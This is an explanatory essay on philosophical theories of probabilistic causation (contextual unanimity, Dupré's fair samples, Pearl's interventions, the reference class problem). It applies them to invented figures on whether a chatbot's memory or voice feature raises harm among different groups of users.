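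Nancy Cartwright thinks people need causal knowledge to choose between courses of action. Her example is a letter from the insurer TIAA, which told her that the people it insured lived longer on average than the customers of commercial insurers, but that buying a policy wouldn't lengthen her life.

Introducing a cause that passes her condition raises the probability of the effect in any population, which is a good practical reason to care about unanimity. If a company knew that memory raised harm in every background context, it could predict that memory would raise harm in deployment without knowing who the users would be, although it couldn't predict by how much. A positive average effect in an evaluation population doesn't support that prediction.

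### Poisons, matches and Skyrms' weaker condition

Cartwright thinks a cause cannot raise the probability of its effect in some contexts but not in others, because there must be a reason whenever it fails to raise the probability. One possible reason is a correlation with other causes, which the condition already deals with. The other is interaction, where two factors together act like a single factor with a different effect. In her example, swallowing either an acid or an alkali can kill, but swallowing both may do no harm.

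Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people who swallow only acid die, 80% of people who swallow only alkali die, and people who swallow both or neither survive. Acid then raises the probability of death from 0 to 80% for people who have taken no alkali but lowers it from 80% to 0 for people who have, so it fails the condition. Cartwright replies that we should state the causal truths more fully: acid without alkali causes death, alkali without acid causes death, and the two together do not.

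She argues that restricting a causal claim to the contexts where it holds won't always save it. Some other factor, or combination of factors, has to mark off exactly the cases in which the probability fails to rise, and it must itself meet the condition. Isolation could be such a factor in the first memory example. The harm rate is higher with isolation, rising from 10 to 40 per 1,000 without memory and from 5 to 60 with it, so isolation meets the condition if it causes harm and doesn't merely accompany it.

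Stating interactions in full makes many ordinary causal claims false as they stand. Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, points out that by the strict condition, striking a match doesn't cause it to light, because striking it makes no difference where there is no oxygen. Cartwright could reply that striking a match in oxygen causes it to light. Twardy and Korb (2004), in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation*, add that by the same condition, a poison wouldn't cause death if a perfect antidote existed, and a firing squad wouldn't cause death if a victim might be about to have a heart attack. In her paper, Cartwright amends the condition so that a context in which the effect is certain anyway doesn't count against the cause, as long as the effect isn't certain in every context. This deals with the heart attack, but she makes no similar allowance for contexts in which the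 effect is impossible anyway, so striking a match still doesn't count as causing it to light.

Skyrms handles all three cases with a looser requirement: a cause must make its effect more likely in one or more background contexts, and must not make it less likely in any. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, calls this Pareto dominance, after the economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Striking a match meets this condition because it makes a flame more likely when there is oxygen and has no effect when there isn't. The condition is weaker than Cartwright's but keeps most of the practical benefit, because a capability that raises harm in some contexts and lowers it in none can't lower harm on average, whatever the mix of users.

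Acid still fails because it saves people who have swallowed alkali, and the memory feature in the first example fails too. Under either condition, a capability doesn't count as a cause of harm if it lowers harm in even one context, however few people that context contains. John Dupré's later objection about a rare gene relies on this.

### Eells' four classes

A test that only separates causes from non-causes puts the memory feature in the same category as a feature that does nothing. Ellery Eells, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, avoided this by using four classes. A factor C is a positive cause of an outcome E if it raises the probability of E in every background context, and a negative cause if it lowers that probability in every context. C is neutral if it makes no difference in any context, and a mixed cause in all other cases.

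Eells also held that a general causal statement relates a cause, an effect and a population. "Memory causes harm" is therefore incomplete without a population. As Hitchcock explains, a full statement also includes the population's type, because the same people can be described as, for instance, "adults" or "users of this chatbot". The type determines the probabilities, which are the frequencies that would appear in an endless imaginary series of populations of that type, so they needn't match the counts in any one sample.

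The table classifies memory in both invented examples, assuming that isolation was fixed before users got the feature and is the only other relevant factor.

| Population | Suppes' verdict on memory | Eells' class, for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1, 20% isolated | Neither causes nor prevents harm | Mixed |
| Example 1, 50% isolated | Genuine cause of harm | Mixed |
| Example 1, isolated users only | Genuine cause of harm | Positive |
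| Example 1, other users only | Genuine cause of avoiding harm | Negative |
| Example 2, everyone | Genuine cause of avoiding harm | Positive |

In the first example, Eells' classification for the whole population doesn't change with the share of isolated users, as long as there are some users of each kind. In the second, his method also gives the right answer where the pooled rates are misleading. Calling memory mixed among all users and positive among isolated ones is not a contradiction, because the two statements are about different populations.

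The label "mixed" covers both memory in the first example, which has opposite effects in different groups, and striking a match, which has an effect in one context and none in another. Someone who knows only that a capability is mixed therefore can't tell whether it protects anybody.

To find the classes, an evaluator has to hold fixed every factor that affects the probability of harm, either with the capability or without it, except factors that the capability itself affects. Suppose age made no difference to harm among people using an AI without memory but a large difference among people using one with memory. The evaluator would still have to hold age fixed, but a search for risk factors among people who don't yet have the capability could miss age.

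Hitchcock says that Eells' defence of unanimity rests partly on the precision of these classes. Weinberger reports another common explanation, that Eells wanted an account of causal laws and that laws shouldn't depend on how common the background factors are.

Weinberger also points out that Eells can adjust the choice of population to preserve unanimity. If a cause acts only on people who have some factor X, Eells can split the population by X and get unanimity in each group. Weinberger thinks this is useful only to somebody who already believes that a cause must have a single direction within a population. That is a fair criticism of unanimity as an account of what causation is. But an evaluator has a separate reason to split the population, which is to warn isolated users that memory is dangerous for them without giving everyone else the same warning.

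### Can anyone know that a group is causally alike?

Suppes doubted that Cartwright's condition could be applied. He said nobody could know that the men compared in the Norwegian study of vitamin A and lung cancer were alike in every other cause of the disease, and that the same is true of most studies outside the laboratory and many inside it. He also doubted that "causally homogeneous", Cartwright's term for a situation where all the other causes are the same, has a clear meaning.

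Twardy and Korb call a group objectively homogeneous for an effect if no property that could be worked out from facts available up to the time of the cause changes the probability of the effect within the group. Epistemic homogeneity requires only that nobody knows of such a property. A group is homogeneous relative to a causal model if none of the model's other variables makes a difference, leaving aside those downstream of the effect. This last version is close to Suppes' own practice of judging causes relative to a set of concepts, but Twardy and Korb treat the model as an attempt to describe the objectively homogeneous groups, so it can turn out to be wrong. They argue that scientists often discover a cause that an earlier explanation left out and replace the explanation.

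This answers Suppes' doubt about meaning better than his doubt about knowledge, because an evaluator can never be sure that no further factor would split a group again. Weinberger observes, however, that removing confounding doesn't require holding every cause fixed. Random assignment removes it even when nobody knows what the other causes are, but the effect a trial measures within a group is then an average over all the contexts in that group.

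Such averages can prove that a capability is a mixed cause, but not that it is a positive one. Suppose a large randomised trial finds that memory adds 20 harms per 1,000 among isolated users and prevents 5 per 1,000 among the others. An average can't be positive unless at least one of the numbers in it is positive, so memory must raise harm in some context among the isolated users. By the same reasoning, it must lower harm in some context among the others. Memory is therefore a mixed cause in the whole population, however much users differ within each group. A trial that found an increase in both groups wouldn't prove that memory is a positive cause, because either group may contain a smaller one that memory protects. Suppes' objection therefore applies only to claims to have verified unanimity.

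### Direction without strength

Twardy and Korb also reject unanimity, but because it isn't strict enough. A treatment that raises the probability of survival by 300% in one kind of cancer patient and by 5% in another meets the requirement, but calling both effects "positive" hides a difference that matters to every patient. They would state the size and direction of the effect for each objectively homogeneous group. Anyone with those figures can also tell whether the effects all have the same direction.

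Twardy and Korb argue that, outside microphysics, finding all the factors that could reverse an effect is in practice no easier than finding all the factors that could change its size, so requiring unanimity doesn't reduce the knowledge needed. They add that unanimity doesn't match how people normally talk about causes. People say that smoking causes cancer without having checked whether it is harmless or even protective in some group.

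Unanimity also gives too narrow a view of interaction. Twardy and Korb say that Eells and others identified interaction with the mixed cases, where an effect changes direction between groups. But two causes can also interact by strengthening each other. In the second invented example, memory adds 10 harms per 1,000 among isolated users and 5 among the rest, so its effect depends on isolation even though it increases harm in both groups.

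Unanimity is still useful in practice, because a decision sometimes depends only on the direction of an effect. But their argument shows that when an evaluator has the effects for each group, a verdict of "positive" is a poor substitute for them.

Their own proposal has difficulty with contraceptive pills, which can cause thrombosis but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. In the figures they cite, pregnancy multiplies the risk by 12 and one type of pill multiplies it by 3. If the pill prevented every pregnancy, the two effects would cancel out in a population where 2 in 11 women would otherwise become pregnant, since 2/11 × 12 + 9/11 × 1 = 3.

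If earlier facts settle which women would become pregnant without the pill, there are two background contexts. The pill lowers the risk of thrombosis from 12 to 3 for women who would become pregnant and raises it from 1 to 3 for those who would not, so it is a mixed cause. But if pregnancy is a matter of chance and every woman has the same 2 in 11 probability of it without the pill, there is only one context. The pill then makes no difference to the probability of thrombosis, so it is neutral, although it affects thrombosis by two routes.

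Cartwright (1988), in *Reply to Ellery Eells*, rejects the neutral verdict in such cases. She says, contrary to her own 1979 condition, that the pill both causes and prevents thrombosis, even when it leaves the probability of thrombosis unchanged. Twardy and Korb keep homogeneous groups but add a diagram of the causal routes. Under their revised criterion, C causes E if changing C would change the probability of E when all but one of the routes between them are blocked. With pregnancy held fixed, the pill raises the risk of thrombosis, so it counts as a cause. This test shows only that the pill has some effect on thrombosis. To measure its overall effect, they return to groups defined by facts settled before a woman took the pill.

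## The view that a cause acts on average in a stated population

Under contextual unanimity, a single small group can determine whether something counts as a cause. In 1984 the philosopher John Dupré objected to this with a hypothetical case in which scientists discover a very rare gene whose carriers are less likely to get lung cancer if they smoke. Smoking would then prevent lung cancer in one background context, so by the unanimity test it wouldn't count as a cause of lung cancer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique*, it seems unlikely that anyone would respond to the discovery by giving up the claim that smoking causes lung cancer.

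If few people carry the gene, it barely changes the average effect of smoking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer from 1% to 12% in people without the gene and lowers it from 1% to 0.5% in carriers. If one person in 10,000 is a carrier, smoking raises the risk by an average of 10.999 percentage points across the population, compared with 11 points in people without the gene.

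In *Probabilistic Causality: A Rejoinder to Ellery Eells*, Dupré (1990) points out that the argument works even if the gene doesn't exist. Nobody has evidence that rules out a minority of people for whom smoking lowers the risk of lung cancer, and probably nobody ever could. So if a cause must act in the same direction in every context, nobody has good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer.

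### Fair samples

Dupré proposed that C causes E in a population if it raises the probability of E in a fair sample, meaning a sample with the same mix of other relevant factors as the population. In symbols, with K1, K2 and so on as the background contexts, C causes E if and only if

Σ P(E | C, Ki) × P(Ki) > Σ P(E | not C, Ki) × P(Ki)

Σ means "add up over all the contexts", and P(Ki) is the share of the whole population in context Ki. Each context has the same weight on both sides, so a difference in the mix of contexts can't reverse the result.

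In the second invented memory example, memory raised harm from 40 to 50 per 1,000 among isolated users and from 5 to 10 among the others, but the pooled rate was 12 per 1,000 lower with memory because isolated users mostly left it off. Suppose half of all users have memory on. Isolated users make up 10% of those with it on and 60% of those with it off, so they are 35% of the population. The left side of Dupré's formula is then 0.35 × 50 + 0.65 × 10 = 24 per 1,000, and the right side is 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 5 = 17.25. Memory therefore causes harm in this population, raising it by an average of 6.75 per 1,000.

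Dupré modelled the fair sample on a controlled experiment. To test whether smoking causes lung cancer, researchers could in principle pick infants at random and force half of them to smoke for life. Since that isn't permitted, Dupré needed a version for people who choose whether to smoke, and he credits his opponent Ellery Eells with working it out. In this version, researchers pick smokers and non-smokers so that the other known causes of lung cancer are as common in each sample as in the general population, and then compare the samples' lung cancer rates.

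The average doesn't have to be taken over the general population. Dupré notes that the philosopher Ronald Giere would instead adjust the comparison group to match the people who have the suspected cause. In the memory example, adjusting both groups to match the people who have memory on gives an average effect of 5.5 per 1,000, and adjusting them to match the people who have it off gives 8. All three averages are correct. The 5.5 measures memory's effect on its present users, the 8 measures the effect it would have on people who don't use it yet, and the 6.75 measures the difference between everyone having it and nobody having it.

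### Eells' reply and Dupré's rejoinder

Eells (1987), in *Probabilistic Causality: Reply to John Dupré*, defends unanimity. By Dupré's account, Eells argues that Dupré had overlooked that a causal claim always concerns a particular population. On this view, smoking is a mixed cause of lung cancer in the population as a whole, a positive cause among people without the gene and a negative cause among carriers. A defender of unanimity can therefore accept that smoking is a positive cause of cancer for nearly everyone.

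Dupré agrees with Eells that causal claims need a population, but disagrees about how narrow it has to be. On Eells' account, people can't know which population a claim applies to until they have identified every factor that could change the direction of the effect. Dupré wants claims to be about populations that people can pick out beforehand. If researchers later find a group in which the effect is reversed, he thinks they have added to the original claim without refuting it.

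Dupré also counts the contexts. With 33 yes-or-no factors there are about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive, and he thinks heart attacks could easily depend on that many factors. Many contexts would be empty, and most of the rest would hold one or two people. If empty contexts count, nobody can find out whether smoking passes the test. If they don't, the birth of one baby with a unique constitution could make it false that smoking causes lung cancer.

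Eells can avoid the problem of the baby because he defines probabilities by an endless imaginary series of populations, in which even the rarest context has a rate. Dupré foresees this reply and considers it intolerable for a theory of causes to depend on facts so far from anything researchers could measure.

Eells had his own counterexample, in which smoking lowers the risk of heart attacks in people who exercise and raises it in people who don't. By the fair-sample test, whether smoking causes heart attacks then depends on how many people exercise, which Eells found unacceptable. Dupré accepts this result. Smoking might have protected everybody's heart if human biochemistry had been different, and he sees no reason why people's habits should matter less than their biochemistry.

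The memory feature in the first invented example has this structure, since it adds 20 harms per 1,000 among isolated users and prevents 5 per 1,000 among the others. By Dupré's test, memory prevents harm in a population with 10% isolated users and causes harm in one with 50%. This is a reasonable way to talk if the speaker names the population. But with 20% isolated users, memory neither causes nor prevents harm by his test, although among 10,000 users it harms 40 more isolated people and 40 fewer of the others. Eells' label "mixed" at least indicates that memory has effects in this population.

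Dupré's strongest argument is that if averages don't count as causal, we learn almost nothing about causes from experiments. A controlled experiment is the best evidence anyone has that one thing causes another, and it measures an average. He concedes in a footnote that experiments would still show that the treatment causes the effect in some population or other, which "does not strike me as exciting news".

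Eells called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept", a phrase he and Elliott Sober had already used in 1983. He said that generalisations that depend on how common the background factors are are merely derived from more basic laws. Dupré replied that Eells ties every probabilistic cause to a population, so all of Eells' probabilistic laws would be derived too. He called Eells' view covert determinism because it assumes that some complete list of factors settles which way each cause acts, and he saw no reason to believe that such a list exists.

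Eells narrowed the gap in 1991 by using the difference between the two sides of Dupré's formula as a measure, which he called "average degree of causal significance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the two philosophers agree about which factors are causally relevant and disagree only about how to use the word "cause". It describes Dupré's usage as closer to ordinary speech and Eells' as more precise. Someone who knows the size of each group and the effect in it can work out both verdicts, so no factual dispute remains in the memory example.

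### Observing and intervening

Dupré's definition of a fair sample doesn't specify which factors are relevant, so researchers can't use it to tell when their sample is fair enough. Weinberger thinks Eells was right to dismiss the proposal for this reason. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have since developed a general account, which begins by distinguishing what people learn by observing from what happens when they intervene.

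Pearl writes P(H | do(C)) for the probability of harm if everyone in the population received the capability C, whatever they would have chosen. The ordinary P(H | C) is the probability of harm among the people who have C. An ideal intervention determines who has C independently of anything that normally influences this, and it affects harm only through C. Assigning C to each user by a coin toss comes close to an ideal intervention.

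In the second invented example, with half of all users having memory on, the two probabilities lead to opposite conclusions:

| Harms per 1,000 | With memory | Without memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing who has it: P(H given C) | 14 | 26 | −12 |
| Intervening: P(H given do(C)) | 24 | 17.25 | +6.75 |

Learning that a user has memory on is good news because that user probably isn't isolated, but switching memory on doesn't make a user any less isolated.

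In *Simpson's Paradox: An Anatomy*, Pearl applies the distinction to a doctor with a new patient. The patients in the doctor's data chose their own treatment, but the doctor will choose the new patient's, so the pooled recovery rates of the earlier patients may not apply. A company considering switching memory on for everybody has the same problem with the harm rates of users who switched it on themselves.

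For two groups, the formula for the effect of an intervention is

P(H | do(C)) = P(H | C, G) × P(G) + P(H | C, not G) × P(not G)

This formula differs from the one for the pooled rate only in that it weights group G by its share of the whole population, P(G), instead of its share of the people who have the capability, P(G | C). Under random assignment the two shares are equal, apart from chance, so researchers can estimate the effect in a randomised trial directly from the pooled rates.

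The right-hand side is the same sum that Dupré used. The newer theory adds the conditions under which the sum measures an effect. Within each group, people with and without the capability must have the same risk of harm apart from any effect of the capability, and the capability must not change which group people are in. These are assumptions about causes, so they can't be established from the data alone. The effect is "identified" when the assumptions are strong enough for the observed probabilities to determine a single value for it. If an unmeasured factor influences both who has memory and who comes to harm, the same observed rates may be consistent with memory being harmful or harmless.

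### The causal sure-thing principle

When the same weights appear on both sides, a useful guarantee follows. Pearl (2016) traces it in *The Sure-Thing Principle* to a story the statistician Leonard Savage told in 1954. A businessman is considering whether to buy property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. Savage concluded that he should buy without waiting for the result.

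The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a flaw in the principle by changing the story. Suppose the election is for mayor, buying the property would help the Democrat win, and the businessman thinks the Democrat would ruin the city. The purchase would be a good deal after the election, whoever won, but it may be a terrible one beforehand, because it makes the worse result more likely.

Jeffrey therefore limited the principle to cases in which the act and the state of the world are statistically independent. Pearl thinks this rules out too much, because people with certain traits are often more likely to seek a treatment, and the principle can still hold for the treatment's effects. Following Allan Gibbard and William Harper, he excludes only cases in which the act itself changes the probability of the state. The result for populations is the causal sure-thing principle: an action that raises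 the probability of an outcome in every group also raises it overall, as long as the action doesn't change any group's share of the population.

If a fraction w of the population is in the first group with or without the action, the average effect is w times the first group's effect plus (1 − w) times the second group's effect. This sum is positive when both effects are positive.

A betting game devised by the statistician Colin Blyth shows why an association reversal doesn't violate the principle. In a version based on the second memory example, a player chooses whether to draw a random user with memory on or one with it off, then bets that this user will escape harm. Among isolated users, and also among the others, a user without memory is the better bet. But a player who doesn't know the user's group should bet on someone with memory, because 14 in 1,000 users with memory come to harm,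 compared with 26 in 1,000 without it. The player's choice changes the probability of drawing an isolated user, which is 10% with one choice and 60% with the other, so the condition about shares isn't met.

The condition also fails when a product moves people between groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without memory 20% of users are isolated at the end of a year, and the harm rates are 40 per 1,000 among the isolated and 10 among the rest. With memory, the rates fall to 35 and 8, but 50% of users end the year isolated. An evaluator who groups people by their isolation at the end of the year will see less harm in both groups, although the overall rate has risen from 16 to 21.5 per 1,000.

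Medicine has a version of this problem called stage migration. Better tests find mild cases of a disease in people doctors would previously have counted as healthy. These people are sicker than the rest of the healthy group but healthier than most of the patients they join, so reclassifying them raises average survival in both groups even if nobody lives longer.

### What an average implies about the groups

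While the sure-thing principle is an inference from the groups to the whole population, Weinberger argued from the population to the groups in a 2015 paper. If a capability has a positive average effect in a population, it must have a positive effect in at least one group, however the population is divided, as long as the groups aren't defined by a mediator. This is because an average of numbers that are all zero or negative can't be positive. Mediators are an exception because dividing people by one can hide the effect in every group, as with smoking and tar.

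Weinberger's result is close to the fact that Dupré dismissed as unexciting in 1990, but it answers a worry that drove people towards unanimity. The worry was that dividing the data in a new way could show that a seemingly causal association was spurious. Philosophers who had no general account of confounding could only be sure of avoiding this by dividing the population by every cause of the effect. But if researchers have correctly identified an average effect, no new division can make it vanish everywhere, except a division by mediators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore says that the result vindicates Dupré's tolerance of average effects.

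The average effect can be positive even when the groups with a positive effect are small. If 30% of users in the first memory example are isolated, the average effect is 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5 = +2.5 per 1,000, so memory causes harm on average even though it reduces harm among the other 70% of users.

An average effect of zero doesn't imply that the effect is positive in any group, because the average is zero both when the feature does nothing and when opposite effects cancel out.

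Researchers can sometimes detect hidden differences from averages if they have more than one. Pearl's *Detecting Latent Heterogeneity* describes three kinds of case in which statistical averages alone can prove that a population contains groups that respond differently, even if nobody knows what the groups are. One is randomised trials with a yes-or-no treatment.

To apply this to the second memory example, suppose a company runs a randomised trial and finds harm rates of 24 per 1,000 with memory and 17.25 without. Its ordinary records show that half of all users switch memory on when given the choice, and that the harm rate is 14 per 1,000 among them and 26 among the others. The trial's 17.25 must be the average of 26 and the rate that people who choose memory would have without it, so that rate is 8.5. Memory therefore adds 5.5 harms per 1,000 among people who choose it. The same calculation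 gives an effect of 8 among people who don't. If memory acts in the same way whether or not people choose it, users can't all respond alike, and the company can learn this without asking anyone about isolation. But the method would miss the opposite effects in the first example if isolated users made up 20% of both groups, because the average effect would be zero in each.

Inferring effects on individuals from effects in groups takes a further step. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) disputes Weinberger's claim that if intelligence causes differences in test scores across a population, changing at least one person's intelligence would change that person's score. Borsboom replies that a group needn't be a single person. He adds that some variables only describe where people stand relative to others. A cyclist who won a race could have finished second without riding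 any differently if somebody else had ridden faster. Similarly, a person's position on a scale of intelligence could fall because everyone else's rose.

Borsboom's point about relative position doesn't affect the memory example. He accepts that smoking is a fact about the smoker alone, so changing it means changing the person, and the same is true of having memory switched on. But a general effect still doesn't establish what caused one person's misfortune. The philosopher Elliott Sober writes that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for Harry's smoking to have caused his heart attack that smoking is a positive causal factor in the population that contains him.

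### Weinberger's case against probability-raising

In *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, Weinberger goes further and argues that Suppes, Cartwright, Eells and their critics started from the wrong question when they asked in which contexts a cause has to raise the probability of its effect. In the causal diagrams that many researchers now use, an arrow from memory to harm means only that changing memory would change the probability of harm against at least one background, not whether memory increases or reduces harm. The arrow belongs in the diagram for the first memory example even when 20% of users are isolated and the average effect is zero.

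Weinberger traces the mistake to an ambiguity in the word "confounder". When critics say that family wealth confounds a study of how a college degree affects income, they often mean that wealth is a rival explanation of why graduates earn more. This assumes there is a positive effect to explain. In the technical sense, a confounder is a factor that biases the measurement of an effect, whatever the effect's size or direction. People who think of confounders as rival explanations will tend to look for special contexts that reveal the cause's true direction.

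As evidence, Weinberger quotes a passage in which Eells defends unanimity as a way to control for spurious correlations. Comparing people within the same background context does remove that bias. Requiring the effect to have the same sign in every context removes no further bias, because the comparison within each context is already unbiased. If the effect differs between contexts, that difference is real, and the effect in one context is no more real than the effect in another.

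Other philosophers hold a similar view for different reasons. Papineau's *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025) argues that probabilistic theories of causation can't satisfactorily explain why researchers' methods of causal inference succeed.

Weinberger's argument is convincing about what causation is, but a company can't decide whether to release a feature if it knows only that the feature makes some difference to harm, which is all a causal arrow means on his view. Weinberger would agree, since he says that researchers can get the direction and size from the data once they have identified the effect, and that measuring effects in separate groups is often useful. He also grants that in everyday speech "C causes E" implies that C promotes E. So anyone who publishes the sentence "memory causes harm" is making a claim about direction, and readers need to know which population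 it holds for.

### Carrying an effect to another population

Weinberger illustrates average effects with exercise. Suppose regular exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 0.2 for people with a family history of it and by 0.1 for everyone else. If a quarter of the population has a family history, the average reduction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.125. If half does, the average reduction is 0.15, even though the effect in each group is the same.

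An evaluator can use this calculation to go from an evaluation population to a deployment population: multiply each group effect by that group's share of the deployment population, and add the results. With the group effects from the first memory example, it looks like this:

| Isolated share in deployment | From isolated users | From other users | Average effect per 1,000 | Change per million users |
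|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 20 = +2 | 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 | −2.5 | 2,500 fewer harmed |
| 20% | 0.2 × 20 = +4 | 0.8 × (−5) = −4 | 0 | No change |
| 50% | 0.5 × 20 = +10 | 0.5 × (−5) = −2.5 | +7.5 | 7,500 more harmed |

The evaluation population's mix doesn't appear in the table, so an evaluator can still use a trial with 10% isolated users to predict the effect on a population with 50%. But the mix affects how precise the prediction is. Suppose a trial has 10,000 people with memory and 10,000 without, and 10% of each group are isolated. The standard error of the average effect, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 1.5 per 1,000 for the trial's own mix. It rises to about 4.9 when the evaluator reweights the results to a population with 50% isolated users, because isolated users are a tenth of the participants but now count for half of the estimate. The predicted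 effect of +7.5 would then be hard to distinguish from zero. If the company had recruited equal numbers of isolated and other users, the standard error for that population would be about 2.3.

The calculation also helps in planning a study. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, recommend thinking about the distribution of effects before choosing a realistic average. If designers expect memory to add 20 harms per 1,000 among the 10% of users who are isolated and have no effect on the rest, they should plan for an average effect of 2 per 1,000, not 20.

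One of the two assumptions behind reweighting is that each group effect is the same in deployment as in the evaluation. This can fail even if people respond as they did before, because a group effect is an average over the group's members. Suppose the +20 among isolated users came from a trial in which half of them used the chatbot lightly, with an effect of +10, and half used it heavily, with an effect of +30. If all the isolated users in deployment are heavy users, the effect in a population with 50% isolated users is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 5 = +12.5 per 1,000. The evaluator predicted +7.5, so memory would harm 5,000 more people per million than predicted.

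The other assumption is that the evaluation included every relevant group. If the trial recruited only adults and a tenth of the deployed users are teenagers, the effect on teenagers is missing from the sum. The evaluator can still calculate how harmful that effect would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose 10% of the adults are isolated, so that the average effect on adults is −2.5 per 1,000. The overall effect is then 0.9 × (−2.5) + 0.1 × t, where t is the unknown effect on teenagers. Memory increases harm overall if t is more than 22.5 per 1,000, which is only slightly more than its effect on isolated adults.

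## Which groups to compare

Most of the calculations so far have divided users by isolation. An evaluator could also have divided them by age, country or conversation length, and might have reached a different conclusion about memory. Cartwright, Eells and Dupré disagree about what effects something must have across groups to count as a cause, but an evaluator has to choose the groups before applying any of their tests.

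### The reference class problem

In 1876 the English logician John Venn discussed the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and the class of people with tuberculosis, which have different survival rates. He also belongs to many other classes, and the rates don't show which class to use for him. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

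Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every interpretation of probability, not only the one that defines probabilities as frequencies. People who think of probabilities as degrees of belief still have to decide which evidence should settle their belief about Smith, and people who think of them as physical tendencies have to decide which features of Smith's situation produce the tendency. The only accounts that escape the problem put so few constraints on probabilities that they give no guidance.

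Hájek responds to the reference class problem by treating conditional probabilities as basic. Smith then has one probability of survival given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and there is no further "real" one. But an insurer still has to choose which to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about medicine, that calling a probability a degree of belief does not settle which objective facts should constrain it.

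The number of possible classes grows exponentially with the number of attributes recorded. Suppose a company records ten yes-or-no attributes of each user. For each attribute, an evaluator defining a group can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. One combination ignores every attribute and so includes everybody, leaving 59,048 subgroups. Each user belongs to 1,023 of these. With twenty attributes, there are about 3.5 billion subgroups.

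### How narrow should a group be?

Reichenbach's answer was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In a trial with 10,000 people in each arm, dividing people by all ten attributes would leave an average of about ten per arm in each of the 1,024 narrowest groups. If 16 people in 1,000 come to harm, most of these groups will include no one who is harmed, so the evaluator has to stop at broader ones. The rule also doesn't always produce a single class. Suppose the trial gives reliable results for isolated users and for teenagers, but included only a dozen isolated teenagers. An isolated teenager belongs to both reliable classes, and neither is narrower than the other.

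Another answer is to keep dividing until the groups are statistically homogeneous, meaning that no further division would change the rate. Papineau (1985), in *Probabilities and Causes*, explains the appeal of this with an example about penicillin. Suppose 90% of people with a streptococcal infection recover after taking it, but only 10% of those over 70 do. A doctor could explain an old patient's recovery by citing the 90% rate, and could have explained the same patient's failure to recover equally well by citing the 10% rate. Using a homogeneous group prevents the doctor from choosing whichever rate fits the outcome.

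Homogeneity must hold for every possible way of dividing the data. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that nobody with finite data and computation can find a homogeneous class, or even verify that they have one. Evaluators can also combine groups, as in "teenagers or people who live alone". With ten attributes, the number of possible groups has 309 digits.

Papineau argues that finding causes only requires dividing cases by the other causes of the effect that are associated with the suspected cause. If isolated users tend to leave memory off, the evaluator has to compare users who are equally isolated. If a coin toss decides who gets memory, the evaluator can ignore isolation when estimating the average effect, however much harm isolation causes. Dividing by every cause in a deterministic world would mean continuing until the rate of harm in every group was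 0 or 1.

Papineau's rule uses causal knowledge to select the class. *The propensity theory* (2007) also claims to solve the reference class problem using Judea Pearl's approach to causality. Statistics alone works well for some purposes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when somebody makes predictions about many people at once, although they can't solve it for one individual. But predicting who will come to harm is a different task from estimating how a capability affects them.

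### One table with two explanations

Suppose a company adds a voice mode to its chatbot and finds the following figures, which are invented. "Long" means over an hour.

| Invented example 3 | Share without voice | Share with voice | Harms per 1,000 without voice | Harms per 1,000 with voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 80% | 40% | 5 | 5 |
| Long conversations | 20% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
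| Pooled | 100% | 100% | 10 | 20 |

When conversations of all lengths are pooled, those with voice mode have twice the harm rate of those without it. Among conversations of the same length, the two rates are equal. To decide which result to report, the evaluator needs to know why conversations with voice mode are longer.

Suppose the company tossed a coin for each conversation to decide whether to switch voice mode on. Apart from chance variation, voice mode must then have made the conversations longer, and if long conversations cause harm, it doubled the harm rate. An evaluator who compared only conversations of equal length would miss the entire effect. Suppose instead that users switched voice mode on because they were already planning a long conversation. Then voice mode had no effect, and comparing conversations of equal length gives the right answer. Both explanations fit every number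 in the table, so the table alone can't show which is correct.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reichenbach noticed the same ambiguity. Holding a factor fixed can remove an association either because the factor is a common cause, like the air pressure that moves a barometer and brings a storm, or because it lies between cause and effect, like the tar in the lungs that links smoking to lung cancer.

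### Confounders and mediators

A causal graph makes the difference visible by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. Leaving out any direct effect of voice mode, the two explanations look like this:

Length as a confounder: voice mode ← long conversation → harm

Length as a mediator: voice mode → long conversation → harm

The graphs differ only in the direction of one arrow. An evaluator who wants the whole effect of voice mode should split by conversation length if length is a confounder, but not if it is a mediator. If length might be both, the evaluator can instead split by how long each user's conversations were in the month before voice mode became available.

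Splitting by a mediator can answer a narrower question, such as whether voice mode increases harm only by lengthening conversations. If it does, a time limit would remove the extra harm. If voice mode also increases harm among conversations of equal length, a time limit would leave some of it in place. Early figures on Covid-19 show why people may want both overall and within-group comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, although within every age group the share was larger in China. This can only happen if Italy had a larger share of its cases in the age groups most likely to die. A 60-year-old patient would want the figures for their own age, but someone predicting deaths among the next thousand cases in each country would need the overall rates.

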